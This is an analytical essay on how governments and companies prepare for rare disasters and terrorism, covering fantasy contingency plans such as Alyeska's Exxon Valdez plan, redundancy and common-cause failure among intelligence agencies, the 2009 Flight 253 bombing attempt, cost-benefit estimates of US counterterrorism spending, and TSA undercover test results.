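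Real agencies do not always fit one of Wilson's four types, and many do several kinds of work. In *Revisiting James Q. Wilson's Bureaucracy*, Resh and Cho (2019) tried to make his scheme measurable by coding more than 20,000 stated objectives of American federal agencies according to whether the agency's own programmes could achieve them or whether they depended on outside forces. Agencies with mostly observable results performed worse when they were more politicised. Wilson's theory implies this, so the finding supports his view that observability matters, though official objectives may make an agency look better by leaving out whatever it finds hard to achieve.

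Wilson compared the vehicle registry with a nearby McDonald's. The restaurant was faster and friendlier, although its staff were younger, worse paid and subject to far more rules, set out in a six-hundred-page manual. He attributed the difference to constraints on public agencies, which cannot keep what they save, cannot hire and buy as they like, and must serve goals that other people choose. A restaurant manager who shortens the queue sells more hamburgers, while a registry manager who does so attracts people from other offices until the queue is as long as before.

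These constraints apply to an emergency agency as much as to a registry, and they give companies an advantage. But McDonald's succeeds partly because it knows every day how much it has sold. Companies get no such feedback on their preparations for a rare disaster, so a chemical firm's emergency team is in much the same position as a peacetime army. The firm can replace a bad team more easily than a government could, but its managers may never discover that the team is bad.

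Managers who cannot see results can partly make up for this by looking more closely at the work. Wilson recommended going to see for oneself, which he called "soaking and poking". For the police, he suggested small local checks, such as hiring a resident to count the drug dealers on a street at set times, before and after the police try something new. A health ministry could similarly order its warehouse, without notice, to deliver masks to ten hospitals that afternoon. Wilson warned that only a minority of police chiefs were likely to want such checks. Chiefs have little to gain from finding bad news, while the pay and jobs of good private executives depend more on spotting trouble early.

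A strong profession can also maintain standards between tests. Helmuth von Moltke, who took command of the Prussian army in 1857, had to train officers who got no real experience in peacetime. According to *The Case of the Prussian General Staff*, the army admitted 120 young officers a year to its war academy by competitive examination. About 40 finished the course, and Moltke took the best 12 for staff training. Fear of a real enemy helps too. Course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare suggest that the more exposed a state is, the more competitively its armed forces are likely to behave in peacetime.

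Professional norms can keep an organisation preparing for the wrong threat. In the Strategic Studies Institute's *An Army Transformed* (2010), Suzanne Nielsen cites Andrew Krepinevich's argument that the US Army failed to adopt suitable tactics against guerrillas in Vietnam because it believed that wars should be fought by conventional forces with heavy firepower. Nielsen studies the Army's recovery between that war and 1991, which its own senior officers led. She acknowledges the criticism that even the reformed Army failed to retain what it had learned about fighting guerrillas.

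### Plans written to reassure

An agency that has no results to show can still produce a plan. In *Mission Improbable* (1999), the sociologist Lee Clarke called many plans for catastrophes "fantasy documents", which have no chance of working but convince the public, and sometimes the planners, that somebody is in control.

Clarke's main case is the Exxon Valdez oil spill. On 24 March 1989, the tanker ran aground off southern Alaska and lost about 260,000 barrels of oil. Alyeska, a company through which seven oil companies owned and operated the Alaskan pipeline, was responsible for the immediate response. *Organizational Foresight and the Exxon Oil Spill* (Clarke 1989) compares Alyeska's response plan with what happened.

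Alyeska's oil-spill plan had 248 pages, perhaps two-thirds of them maps and lists of equipment. State regulators had insisted that it cover a spill of 200,000 barrels. Alyeska gave this about two pages and called such a spill highly unlikely. Its planners assumed light winds, low waves, perfect communications and smooth co-operation between agencies. They expected floating barriers to surround the ship within five hours, and crews to recover half the oil at sea and another 15% from the shore.

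The only barge that could carry the booms had been unloaded, and reloading it took ten hours. It took at least 35 hours to get a boom around the ship. Alyeska had 4,000 gallons of dispersant, a chemical that breaks up oil, but an effective response would have needed nearly 500,000. The sea was calm for two days before winds reached 70 miles an hour, so bad weather does not explain the early failures, which happened in much the same conditions that the planners had chosen.

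Clarke doubted that any quantity of boom could have contained so large a slick, so he disagreed with some people in Alaska who thought the plan was sound and Alyeska had simply carried it out badly. Alyeska had promised to recover 65% of the oil. *Lee Clarke on the Disaster Response—or Lack Thereof—in the Gulf*, which followed BP's 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, explains that planners arrived at such figures by taking assumptions from small spills in sheltered water, where a clean-up can succeed, and applying them almost unchanged to a huge one. Clarke wrote that no response on open water had ever recovered even 20% of the oil.

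More organisation would not necessarily have helped. At least five official plans applied to the Exxon Valdez spill, giving roles to more than a dozen organisations. Local fishermen asked Exxon and then the state to protect an important salmon hatchery at Sawmill Bay. When neither did, the fishermen pooled their money, bought floating boom from as far away as Japan and Europe, and kept the oil out.

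Companies seem as prone to this as governments. Grist (2010) reported that Clarke would apply the term "fantasy documents" to most corporate contingency plans. Clarke thought greed was an inadequate explanation, even though realistic preparation is expensive. Alaska's environmental regulators approved the plan even though they had no profits to protect, and the Coast Guard had reduced its ability to monitor ships near the port. After twelve years without a catastrophe, everyone involved had begun to discount the evidence that one could happen.

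Governments also write such plans without help from industry. Guillén (2001), reviewing Clarke's book, highlights the US Postal Service's plan for nuclear war, which specified who would replace dead managers and what transport would be available. Members of Congress examined the plan in the early 1980s and asked who would be left to write or read letters. This outside inspection worked because the members questioned the plan's assumptions, whereas Alaska's regulators had relied on the industry's assurances.

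It is less clear how much harm these documents do. Guillén complains that Clarke sometimes treats them as idle paperwork and sometimes as dangerous because people who believe in a plan stop being vigilant. Guillén suspects they are dangerous, and Alyeska's behaviour fits that view. The company once had a team that worked only on oil spills, but in the early 1980s it gave the team's members other main duties. Clarke's cases cannot show how common fantasy documents are, because he went looking for them. He also describes disasters in which realistic planning reduced the damage.

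Realistic planning usually involves practising under bad conditions. Clarke contrasted Alyeska with nuclear operators and airline pilots, who train for emergencies in simulators. He also mentioned air safety inspectors who welcome even inaccurate accident reports, because the reports may reveal a weakness nobody had thought of. Organisations that do these things can learn some of what they would learn from a real disaster, with much less harm.

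Outsiders can also check a plan's assumptions against experience, often without access to secrets. Before the Exxon Valdez left port, anyone who knew how little oil earlier crews had recovered at sea could have seen that the assumed 65% recovery was implausible.

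## Overlapping agencies: waste or insurance

If an agency can prepare badly without anyone noticing, a government might protect itself by giving several agencies the same job. The United States did this on a large scale after 2001, partly by design and partly because many organisations took up counterterrorism at once.

### How much overlap there was

Priest and Arkin counted 1,271 government organisations and 1,931 private companies working on counterterrorism, homeland security and intelligence. They estimated that 854,000 people held top-secret clearances. Analysts published about 50,000 intelligence reports a year, so many that officials routinely ignored a lot of them. Fifty-one federal organisations and military commands tracked the flow of terrorist money. Most did not know that others were doing similar work, and no agency led the effort.

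Two of these counts are misleading. The methodology note to The Washington Post's *Top Secret America* (2010) explains that the 1,271 organisations are sub-units of 45 larger ones, such as the FBI. Units that share a boss can coordinate more easily than separate agencies can, so the system was less fragmented than that count suggests. It was also larger than the count of top-secret clearances suggests. The Federation of American Scientists (2011) reported that the official number of these clearances in October 2010 was 1,419,051.

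The number of organisations doesn't prove duplication, since they might be doing different things. Richard Immerman was better placed to judge, because he oversaw standards of analysis for the Director of National Intelligence until early 2009. He told Priest and Arkin that he saw "tremendous overlap" in what analysts worked on, and no systematic division of labour between them. He called this the "soccer ball syndrome", because everybody rushed to cover whatever had just happened.

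Vice Admiral John Scott Redd, the National Counterterrorism Center director who had told Custer that the Center served policymakers, thought the system worked well. Dennis Blair, the Director of National Intelligence until May 2010, said that much of the apparent redundancy was "tailored intelligence for many different customers". Redd's point about policymakers is a fair reply to a field commander, but a poor one to the intelligence officials who told Priest and Arkin that the Center's reports were neither better nor more original than those of the CIA or the FBI. Blair sounded less sure a few weeks later, when he said the American attitude after 2001 had been that "if it's worth doing, it's probably worth overdoing".

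Redd and Blair in effect denied that the agencies did the same work. One could instead admit the overlap and argue that it made the country safer. Someone defending a particular office has to choose between these arguments, because a unit that does different work for a different customer isn't much of a backup.

### The arithmetic of backups

The political scientist Martin Landau made the classic case for duplication in *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969). He had been on an aircraft that made an emergency landing, and the pilot later described using other parts of the aircraft to compensate for a faulty rudder. Engineers create redundancy by having several units do the same job, so that one can succeed where another fails. Landau thought reformers who treated all duplication in government as waste were removing the same protection.

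Suppose that three units look for terrorist plots and each misses 10% of them. If their misses are independent, so that a miss by one makes a miss by another no more likely, the chance that all three miss a plot is:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

Together they miss only 0.1% of plots. Building a single unit that good would probably be much harder than adding two mediocre ones.

Now suppose that half of each unit's 10% comes from a shared fault, such as a database that omits the same names for everybody. This fault hides 5% of plots from all three units. To reach a total of 10%, each unit must also miss about 5.3% of the remaining plots for reasons of its own. The chance that all three miss a plot is then:

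0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³ ≈ 0.0501

Engineers call a single fault that disables several units at once a common-cause failure. Suppose one unit would miss 100 out of 1,000 plots, and 50 of those misses come from a fault that all units share. Two units would miss 53. Three would miss 50, about fifty times as many as if their failures were independent, and a hundred units would still miss 50. A government that already has two units could catch only three more plots by adding another, but about 25 more by halving how often the shared fault occurs.

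Landau's arithmetic also depends on one success being enough, as it is when any one of several guards can raise the alarm. When agencies each have to do a different part of a job, all of them have to succeed. If three agencies each do their part correctly 90% of the time, the job fails 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%, of the time. With the same error rate, they might fail only once in a thousand times if they repeated each other's work instead of relying on it.

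### When extra guards make a site less safe

After 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites. Sagan (2004) warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that adding them could backfire in three ways.

More guards mean more chances of hiring a traitor. If each guard has a 1% chance of working for the attackers, a force of five has about a 5% chance of containing a traitor, and a force of twenty has about an 18% chance. A traitor is a shared fault because one could disable the whole force. Guards may also make less effort when they know others are on duty, which Sagan called social shirking. The third danger is overcompensation, in which people who feel safer take greater risks. A manager with twice as many guards might, for example, keep dangerous material in a building that is easier to enter.

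The nuclear security researcher Matthew Bunn replied in the same issue of the journal. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, accepted the warning but pointed out that nobody had public data on how strong these effects were. Sagan had illustrated shirking with a lone guard who has a 75% chance of stopping an attack. Each additional guard takes 15 percentage points off everybody's effectiveness, so two guards have a 60% chance each, and both fail 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%, of the time. By the sixth guard, nobody is any use at all. Bunn tried reducing each guard's effectiveness by 15% or 5% of its current level instead. The chances that the whole force stops an attack are then very different:

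| Guards | Each loses 15 points per extra guard | Each loses 15% per extra guard | Each loses 5% per extra guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Bunn considered the percentage versions more plausible because many sites around the world employ large numbers of guards, and their managers presumably don't believe that six guards are useless. This is fairly weak evidence, since managers may also hire guards to reassure the public. But effectiveness does seem unlikely to collapse with so few guards.

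More guards can also make each guard more effective. Guards at some American nuclear plants said they would probably run away from a terrorist attack because they expected to be outgunned. Bunn thought they would be more likely to fight if they expected to win. A larger force can also assign two people to every critical task, so that a traitor is never left alone with it.

Hurried growth is more worrying. Bunn suggested it could tire guards with longer hours, weaken background checks and shorten training, and he cited some evidence of such problems at American plants after 2001. The intelligence agencies had also grown quickly, and a senior official told Priest and Arkin that half of the analysts were relatively inexperienced, having joined in the previous several years.

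Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, put Sagan's three ideas into a computer simulation. In the simulation, shared faults could make a larger force less safe than a smaller one, and shirking made this worse. Overcompensation did not make the system backfire. Because the simulation used Sagan's hypotheses, it tests his reasoning but is not evidence of how often real forces behave like this.

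### The airliner bombing of December 2009

On 25 December 2009, Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab, a 23-year-old Nigerian, tried to blow up Northwest Airlines Flight 253 as it approached Detroit from Amsterdam. The bomb caught fire without exploding, and people on board overpowered him. Al-Qaeda in the Arabian Peninsula, based in Yemen, had organised the plot. The following month, the White House (2010) concluded that the government had enough information to identify him as a likely terrorist and potentially keep him off the aircraft.

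The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the Attempted Terrorist Attack on Northwest Airlines Flight 253* (2010) lists fourteen points of failure. These are the main ones:

| Agency | What it had | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| State Department | A warning from Abdulmutallab's father on 18 November that his son might be under the influence of extremists | A misspelt name in a database search hid the fact that he held a valid American visa |
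| CIA | Several reports related to him | Staff made limited searches and did not circulate a key report until after the attack |
| National Security Agency, which intercepts communications | Information that partly identified him | Its policy was not to nominate people for the terrorism database on partial information |
| FBI | Relevant reports in its own systems | An analyst could not open them because of a wrong setting in her computer profile |
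| National Counterterrorism Center | Access to the relevant reports from other agencies | Analysts did not connect the reports, and the watchlisting office did no further research on him |

Analysts at both the CIA and the Center could see all the relevant information. The White House said this "intentional redundancy" should have added a layer of protection. If each agency had a 10% chance of missing such a plot and their misses were independent, both would miss it only 1% of the time. One failure can't show that the true figure was higher than 1%, but the official reviews give good reasons to think the misses were not independent.

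Analysts at the CIA, the Center and the National Security Agency were all concentrating on attacks that the group might carry out in Yemen rather than in the United States. This was reasonable, because attacks on Americans in Yemen seemed imminent. But all three agencies shared the fault, so consulting a second or third did little to correct it.

The offices also did something much like shirking, though their staff were working hard. The Director of National Intelligence appointed the Intelligence Community Review Panel, led by former CIA deputy director John McLaughlin, to review what had happened. Its *Report to the Director of National Intelligence* (2010) describes how names reached the watchlists. The CIA's watchlisting staff assumed that colleagues in its regional divisions had already searched for damaging information. The Center's watchlisting staff relied on the nominating agencies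 to have done the analysis. The FBI-led Terrorist Screening Center, which made the final decision, relied mainly on the nominations as they arrived. The process depended on each office doing its own part, but each treated the others as backups, so the thorough search the process required might not happen at all.

The State Department could have revoked the visa on its own authority, and the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence thought it should have. Instead, the department relied on the intelligence agencies to decide who was dangerous.

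None of the public reviews gives a clear example of overcompensation. An official may well have put less effort into a case because the system seemed strong, but that would be hard to distinguish from overwork.

### Nobody in charge

Congress had tried to prevent this kind of failure. In 2004 it made the Center the primary organisation for analysing and integrating the government's intelligence on terrorism. Yet the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence found that no agency saw itself as responsible for tracking and identifying all terrorist threats. The Center told the committee in March 2010 that no organisation was solely responsible for connecting the evidence, or for failing to connect it. Its daily threat reports covered only the most serious threats, and no single office examined the rest. Blair told Congress, "Everyone had the dots to connect", but admitted that he had not made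 clear who had primary responsibility.

Officials disagreed about how much had changed since 2001. Blair said the agencies had collected and shared the intelligence this time but failed to understand it. The chairmen of the commission on the 2001 attacks, Thomas Kean and Lee Hamilton, agreed that sharing was not the problem and described the agencies as "awash with data" (ASIS, 2010). Two senators on the committee, Saxby Chambliss and Richard Burr, thought some of the old errors remained. The CIA's delay in circulating a key report supports their view, although it doesn't explain why analysts who had the information also missed the connection.

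These analysts are easy to judge unfairly. The clues about Abdulmutallab were among thousands of messages a day, and the Center's staff had to search more than 28 databases, most with a separate log-on. The Intelligence Community Review Panel thought officers could have made the connections, but was less certain that the rules of the time would have put him on the No Fly list. It compared its work to investigating an air crash, which seldom shows that a whole industry is unsafe. Analysts had also helped stop other plots in 2009, and the public would probably not hear of cases in which one agency caught what another had missed.

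A government can spend enormous sums on counterterrorism and still understaff the office that is supposed to combine the results. The Senate committee found that the Center's analysis directorate had too few staff, and the panel reported that the Center had been due to lose about 35 posts before the attack.

The panel at first regarded the overlap as healthy competition, and the officers it interviewed consistently said that it had played no direct part in the failure. The panel could not settle the question but grew sceptical. The Federation of American Scientists' *Intelligence Lessons from the 2009 Fort Hood Shooting* quotes the panel's concern that the overlap between the Center and the CIA "extends beyond healthy competition" and that turf battles were draining both. Much of the tension concerned the President's Daily Brief, including who would take the lead on its articles. Competing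 for the president's attention gives both agencies a reason to write about the same prominent threats and little reason to pursue obscure ones.

Duplication can leave gaps in this way even when agencies have plenty of people. In November 2009, Major Nidal Hasan, an Army psychiatrist, shot dead 13 people at Fort Hood in Texas. Priest and Arkin reported that the Army's own counterintelligence unit had done little to look for threats among soldiers. Its commander had assigned it to study terrorist affiliations across the United States, which the Department of Homeland Security and 106 FBI task forces were already doing in great depth. The unit might have missed Hasan anyway. An FBI team in San Diego had flagged two suspicious emails and asked the Washington office to look into him, but that office found nothing against him.

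### When overlap helps

Chambliss and Burr defended duplication as a valuable check, but argued that it could not replace giving one agency ultimate responsibility. Blair took a similar view in a directive of 7 April 2010, which the Intelligence Community Review Panel endorsed. He wrote that redundancy was appropriate for important subjects but, without direction, could lead to gaps. Under the directive, several agencies would continue to look for threats, while the Center would track every warning of a plot and make sure that one organisation was responsible for pursuing it until somebody had acted on it or cancelled it.

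This arrangement separates noticing a threat from dealing with it. Several agencies can usefully look for the same threat if they use different sources or start from different assumptions, and if any of them can get somebody to act. But when several agencies could follow up a warning, each has a reason to leave the job to the others. The 51 bodies that tracked terrorist money might have protected the country very well if their methods differed and somebody had collected their findings. With nobody in the lead, having so many bodies mostly made it harder to see that none was responsible for the whole job.

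Even well-organised overlap increases false alarms. If three units each wrongly flag 1% of innocent travellers, and their mistakes are independent, a government that acts on every alarm will stop about 3%. After the 2009 attack, nominations to the watchlists rose so steeply that the panel feared the warnings would become noise. Requiring two units to agree would reduce false alarms but would also remove much of the protection against missed threats.

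Governments can find out whether their backups work without waiting for an attack. American nuclear sites stage mock attacks, and Bunn recommended using them to measure how the size of a guard force affects its performance. He wanted independent teams to design the exercises because guard forces would probably not take seriously the idea that their own members shirk. An intelligence service could similarly scatter clues about fictional suspects through its databases and record which agencies find the suspects. If the agencies all miss the same ones, hiring more analysts to work in the same way will not help much.

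## How to judge protection against rare attacks

A government can pay for security, aim it at the right threat and coordinate its agencies, and still not know whether the protection works. Most people judge security by whether attacks happen, which is a poor guide when attacks are rare.

Suppose terrorists in one country start ten serious plots a year, and the security services stop 95% of them. In another country, terrorists start one plot a year, and the services stop half. Both countries suffer an attack every two years on average, although the first has excellent protection and the second has mediocre protection and few enemies.

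Politicians have little reason to find out whether their country's security measures work. The journalist James Fallows pointed out that someone who supports more security can never be proved wrong, because they can say that a year without attacks shows the measures worked and that an attack shows the country needs more of them. A politician who wants to spend less can never be proved right, and will be blamed for any later attack.

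### Protection, value and competence

People who argue about security spending often confuse three verdicts:

- The measure protects people.
- The measure is worth its cost.
- The organisation behind it is competently run.

Even one guard at one building makes a country very slightly safer, but a measure is cost-effective only if it reduces expected harm by more than it costs. A well-trained guard at a building that nobody wants to attack is competent but poor value. A cheap lock may be good value even if a careless caretaker leaves it open one night in ten. Evidence that a measure protects people is therefore often weak evidence that it is cost-effective or competently run, and the same is true of evidence for either of those judgments.

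### How many attacks would justify the money

The best-known attempt to judge value is a break-even calculation, which works out how many attacks a measure would have to face for its benefits to equal its cost. Mueller and Stewart (2014), in *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending*, applied one to the growth in American counterterrorism after 2001. Mueller is a political scientist and Stewart an engineer. The yearly benefit of a measure is the number of attacks it would face, multiplied by the loss from each attack and by the share of the risk that the measure removes. Setting the benefit equal to the cost gives:

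attacks needed per year = cost ÷ (loss per attack × share of risk removed)

Mueller and Stewart put the extra cost at $75 billion a year, made up of $50 billion for federal agencies, $15 billion for intelligence and $10 billion for state and local governments. One of their examples of the loss from an attack was the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing, which killed three people and injured hundreds. They valued the damage at about $500 million, including the business Boston lost during a manhunt of nearly four days.

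The share of risk removed is an assumption. Mueller and Stewart supposed that the older security measures and a more watchful public removed 45% of the risk, and that the new spending removed another 50%. They considered this generous to the new spending, because governments usually adopt the cheapest effective measures first. With these numbers, the calculation is:

$75 billion ÷ ($500 million × 0.5) = 300 attacks a year

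Without any security, in other words, terrorists would have to carry out a Boston bombing almost every day for the extra money to break even. The new spending would prevent 150 of the 300. The answer changes a great deal with the size of the attack:

| Example | Assumed loss per attack | Attacks needed per year |
|---|---|---|
| Fort Hood shooting, 2009 | $100 million | 1,500 |
| Boston bombing, 2013 | $500 million | 300 |
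| London bombings, 2005 | $5 billion | 30 |
| Attacks of 11 September 2001 | $200 billion | 0.75 |
| Nuclear bomb at a major port | $1 trillion | 0.15 |
| Nuclear bomb at Grand Central Station, New York | $5 trillion | 0.03 |

Three years earlier, Mueller and Stewart (2011), in *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security*, had published a more striking figure of 1,667 attacks a year. The cost was the same $75 billion, but they used a loss of $100 million per attack and assumed that the new spending removed 45% of the risk:

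$75 billion ÷ ($100 million × 0.45) ≈ 1,667 attacks a year

Nearly all of the difference comes from how much damage each article assumed an attack would do. The 2011 article likened a $100 million attack to the car bomb that failed to explode in Times Square in 2010, while the 2014 article put the damage from a similar bomb at roughly $500 million. Since a new guess about one car bomb can change the answer fivefold, these figures are useful only as rough estimates.

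Mueller and Stewart counted 54 cases on the public record in which Islamist terrorists planned or committed violence in the United States in the twelve years after the 2001 attacks. That is 4.5 a year. The terrorists killed 19 people, and some of the plots were as small as setting off a grenade in a shopping-centre bin. Even if every case had caused as much damage as the Boston bombing, the total would have been $27 billion. That is far less than the extra money American governments had already spent on security by 2011, which was about $580 billion above what they would have spent at the 2001 level.

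So few attacks succeeded that it is also hard to believe the threat was large enough to justify the money. If terrorists would have carried out 300 Boston-sized attacks a year without the security, and it stopped 95% of them, about 15 a year would still have succeeded. On Mueller and Stewart's figures, there was one in twelve years. For the threat to have been that large, security would have had to stop all but one of about 3,600 attacks over that period.

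### Plots that nobody hears about

The public record may leave out the plots that matter most. Agencies may keep some of them secret, and prosecutors often charge suspected terrorists with lesser crimes. By one FBI estimate, only one terrorism case in four leads to terrorism charges. If the 54 known cases were a quarter of the true number, there would have been 18 plots a year, still far below 300.

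Mueller and Stewart doubted that many large plots had been kept secret, because agencies usually publicise their successes. Priest had asked officials for examples of undisclosed plots, even in general terms, and received none. This is good evidence against hundreds of hidden plots, though an agency might well hide a few to protect an informant.

Deterrence is harder to dismiss because a person who gives up on an attack may leave no record. Mueller and Stewart replied that a determined terrorist who finds one target guarded can easily choose another. They also asked why there were so few plots in the months after the 2001 attacks, before most of the new security was in place.

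Airport security can be beneficial even when it only diverts terrorists to other targets. Someone who abandons a plan to bomb an airliner and shoots at a recruiting office instead will probably do much less damage, and the formula should count that reduction as a benefit. But deterrence on the scale that the formula requires would need a very large supply of terrorists, and the quiet months after 2001 suggest that there was no such supply.

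### Fear and other indirect costs

The damage from terrorism includes fear, lost business and the government's own reaction. Mueller and Stewart included many of these costs in their estimate of $200 billion for the 2001 attacks. Most of that is economic losses, and lives account for about $20 billion. A study for the Department of Homeland Security suggested valuing lives lost to terrorism at twice the usual figure, which would raise the 2001 total by only a tenth.

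As Friedman's survey suggests, people may also want protection from terrorism for reasons that have little to do with the number of deaths. A government could reasonably give those reasons some weight. But if terrorists would attempt 4.5 attacks a year, preventing half of them would justify spending $75 billion only if each prevented attack would have done about $33 billion of harm, more than sixty times the estimate for Boston.

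The $75 billion excludes $10 billion a year of private spending and nearly $50 billion in indirect costs, such as time spent in airport queues. Some people avoid the queues by driving, which is more dangerous than flying. Mueller and Stewart cite an estimate that this causes 500 or more extra road deaths a year.

War is the largest indirect cost, and the basic calculation excludes it. An attack that provoked another war like the one in Iraq might cost about as much as a nuclear bomb in New York. Better security could be worth a great deal if it made such wars less likely. But after 2001, the United States paid for both the security and the wars.

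### The chance of a catastrophe

The case for the spending is strongest for attacks far worse than any so far. If a nuclear bomb in New York would cost $5 trillion, and the extra $75 billion a year in spending halves the risk, the spending breaks even at 0.03 attacks a year, or one every 33 years. At a chance of 1% a year, it would prevent expected losses of $25 billion a year. At 10% the figure would be $250 billion, and at 0.1% only $2.5 billion. Two people who agree about every ordinary attack can therefore disagree about whether the spending is worthwhile, because they differ on how likely an unprecedented attack is.

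Including ordinary attacks hardly changes this result. Suppose that, without security, terrorists would carry out one Boston-sized attack every year and one attack like those of 2001 every twenty years. Halving those risks would save about $5 billion a year. To justify the rest of the spending, the chance of a nuclear attack would still have to be about 2.8% a year, only slightly below the original 3%.

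Cheney's rule of treating a 1% chance of catastrophe as a certainty does not show that the risk meets Mueller and Stewart's threshold. In *Terror, Security, and Money* (2011), they noted that Cheney was talking about the chance that al-Qaeda had a nuclear weapon at all. Their threshold, 3.3% a year with the 2011 assumptions, was for al-Qaeda both having a weapon and exploding it in a crowded city.

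Insurance prices are some evidence of how likely people with money at stake thought an attack was. In 2009, the median premium for terrorism cover on a property worth $303 million was $9,541. This implies that insurers put the chance of an attack on a given property below 1 in 30,000 a year. These prices are useful evidence about ordinary attacks but less useful for catastrophes, because the federal government had promised to share insurers' terrorism losses.

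The assumption that the spending halves the nuclear risk also needs justification. Much of the money protects buildings, aircraft and public places from guns and small bombs. If the spending removed only 10% of the risk of a nuclear attack, it would break even at 0.15 such attacks a year, or about one every seven years. Mueller and Stewart argued that anyone who fears nuclear terrorism should spend money specifically on preventing it. This seems right, so even a large risk of catastrophe is a weak reason for a general security budget.

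The same calculation gives better results for some programmes. The FBI spent about $3 billion a year on counterterrorism. If it removed 90% of the risk, it would justify that budget by preventing one attack like those of 2001 every sixty years, which many people would find plausible. Mueller and Stewart also thought stronger cockpit doors were good value. They thought the air marshals on some flights and the full-body scanners at airports added almost no protection, though together these cost nearly as much as the FBI's counterterrorism work.

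They concluded that the extra spending as a whole was not justified. That conclusion is very hard to dispute for ordinary attacks. For catastrophes, it depends on a probability that nobody knows and on how much of the spending has any effect on them. Neither result shows whether the agencies were well run, since even a competent agency may not be worth its cost.

### Why floods are easier to judge

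Congress asked for an outside review of how the Department of Homeland Security analyzes risk. The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) found that the department's methods were near the state of the art for earthquakes, floods and hurricanes. But its methods for terrorism were not yet adequate for making decisions, because nobody had tested whether they were valid or reliable. The reviewers said that most of the department's risk analyses deserved "only low confidence."

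Both kinds of analysis divide risk into threat, vulnerability and consequences. For a flood, these are the chance of high water, the chance that the levee fails and the damage if it does. Analysts can often multiply the three and compare their predictions with real floods. Good estimates can still be wrong by a factor of three to ten or more, but the analysts know roughly how wrong they may be.

There are far fewer terrorist attacks to learn from, and terrorists respond to defences. Suppose a city halves the chance that an attack on its railway station would succeed. Multiplying the three quantities would give half the risk, but terrorists who notice the new guards may attack a stadium instead. Because the quantities depend on one another, the National Research Council advised the department not to multiply them for terrorism.

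Some of the department's mistakes in assessing risk can't be blamed on clever enemies. According to a congressional analysis that Mueller and Stewart cite, officials often scored a target out of 80 for its vulnerability and the consequences of an attack, and out of 20 for the likelihood of an attack, then added the two scores. A target with scores of 80 and 0 would therefore rank above one with scores of 50 and 20, even though no one was expected to attack it. The National Research Council also found that the department documented its models poorly and did not submit them to outside experts. It could have done both as easily for terrorism as for floods.

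The contrast suggests that a department's competence in one field is weak evidence of its competence in another, particularly where it cannot compare its predictions with events. Mueller and Stewart's 50% figure is also untested, but this is less of a problem for their method because they calculate how common attacks would have to be to justify the spending, and readers can decide whether that is believable.

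### Undercover tests at airports

Airport security is one of the few parts of counterterrorism where the public has direct evidence of performance. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, screens about two million passengers a day. Undercover testers regularly try to get mock weapons and explosives past its staff. The detailed results are classified, so the public has only official summaries, testimony and leaks.

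Published results of airport security tests have long been poor. Roth (2015), the department's inspector general, told Congress in *TSA* that the latest checkpoint results were "disappointing and troubling". His auditors had tested eight airports and found failures of staff, equipment and procedures. *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports* (Fishel, Thomas and colleagues, 2015) reported that screeners had failed nearly all of the tests, according to officials who spoke to ABC News. Roth also described 2014 tests of checked baggage screening, which found no improvement since 2009 despite more than $550 million of investment.

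Auditors tested checkpoints again in 2017, at 20 airports. *TSA fails most tests in latest undercover operation at US airports* (Kerley and Cook, 2017) quoted a source who said the results were better than in 2015. The same inspector general's office again found problems with staff, procedures and equipment in *Vulnerabilities Continue to Exist in TSA’s Checked Baggage Screening* (DHS OIG, 2022). In 2026, CBS News' *A security warning, buried* reported that another round of checkpoint tests had raised serious concerns, and that the classified report on the tests had stalled inside the department.

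These results do not establish a trend, because the rounds covered different airports and may have used tests of different difficulty. Testers with inside knowledge could make screeners look worse than they are. In 2013 the head of the TSA called its own testers "super terrorists" who knew exactly which weaknesses to exploit. That does not explain the 2015 results, because Roth's testers were auditors with no special knowledge or training. Screeners could also look better than they are if they get advance warning. Defense Daily reported that a 2009 investigation found an internal TSA message had given away descriptions of testers.

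The share of mock weapons that screeners miss also differs from the chance that an attack would succeed. Real attackers also have to obtain a weapon, avoid the police and get past the other layers of security (the TSA counts 20 layers in all). Even a bad checkpoint can be a serious obstacle to a group. If screeners miss four weapons in five, and their misses are independent, five armed attackers have only a 33% chance of all getting through. But if the attackers have found a method that the equipment cannot detect, all five may get through.

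Airport screening can therefore protect people even if it is badly run. Roth seems to have held roughly this view. He thought there was no easy substitute for the checkpoint, because intelligence agencies often do not know who the attackers are. They had not known of 17 of the 19 September 11 hijackers. The tests are much better evidence of how well screening is run than of whether it is worth its cost, which depends on how many attackers it discourages.

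How an agency responds to a failed test is also evidence of its competence. Within a day of seeing the early results in 2015, the secretary of homeland security ordered a plan to fix the problems. Later progress was slower. GAO's *Aviation Security*, a 2019 report from Congress's auditors, examined a process the TSA had set up in 2015 to correct system-wide weaknesses. By September 2018, the TSA had formally resolved none of the nine weaknesses that inspectors had submitted. In some cases officials took up to seven months to decide which office should start work.

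Bumgardner (2019), in *Identifying, Resolving, and Preventing Vulnerabilities in TSA's Security Operations*, told Congress that the TSA had dealt with most of the 136 security recommendations the inspector general's office had made since 2014, but had yet to carry out 39, including one to take account of risk when setting its budget. Some failures can be found without undercover tests. Newhouse (2026), in *Airport workers got security badges before TSA completed background checks, watchdog finds*, reported that the TSA had failed to enforce its own vetting rules at about 20 airports. Some workers kept active badges for months despite security notices that should have disqualified them.

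Private companies do the screening at some American airports, and Roth included some of these in the 2015 tests. He said the results were consistent at every airport. The comparison is limited because the contractors work under the TSA's supervision and follow its procedures. Still, it gives no reason to think that switching to private screeners would be enough to fix the checkpoints.

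## What comparisons between countries and agencies show

Undercover tests show how well one agency does one job. To find out whether spending more usually improves results, researchers have to compare many countries or agencies. Health is a good place to start, because how many young children die is a fairly clear measure of results.

### Health spending and child deaths

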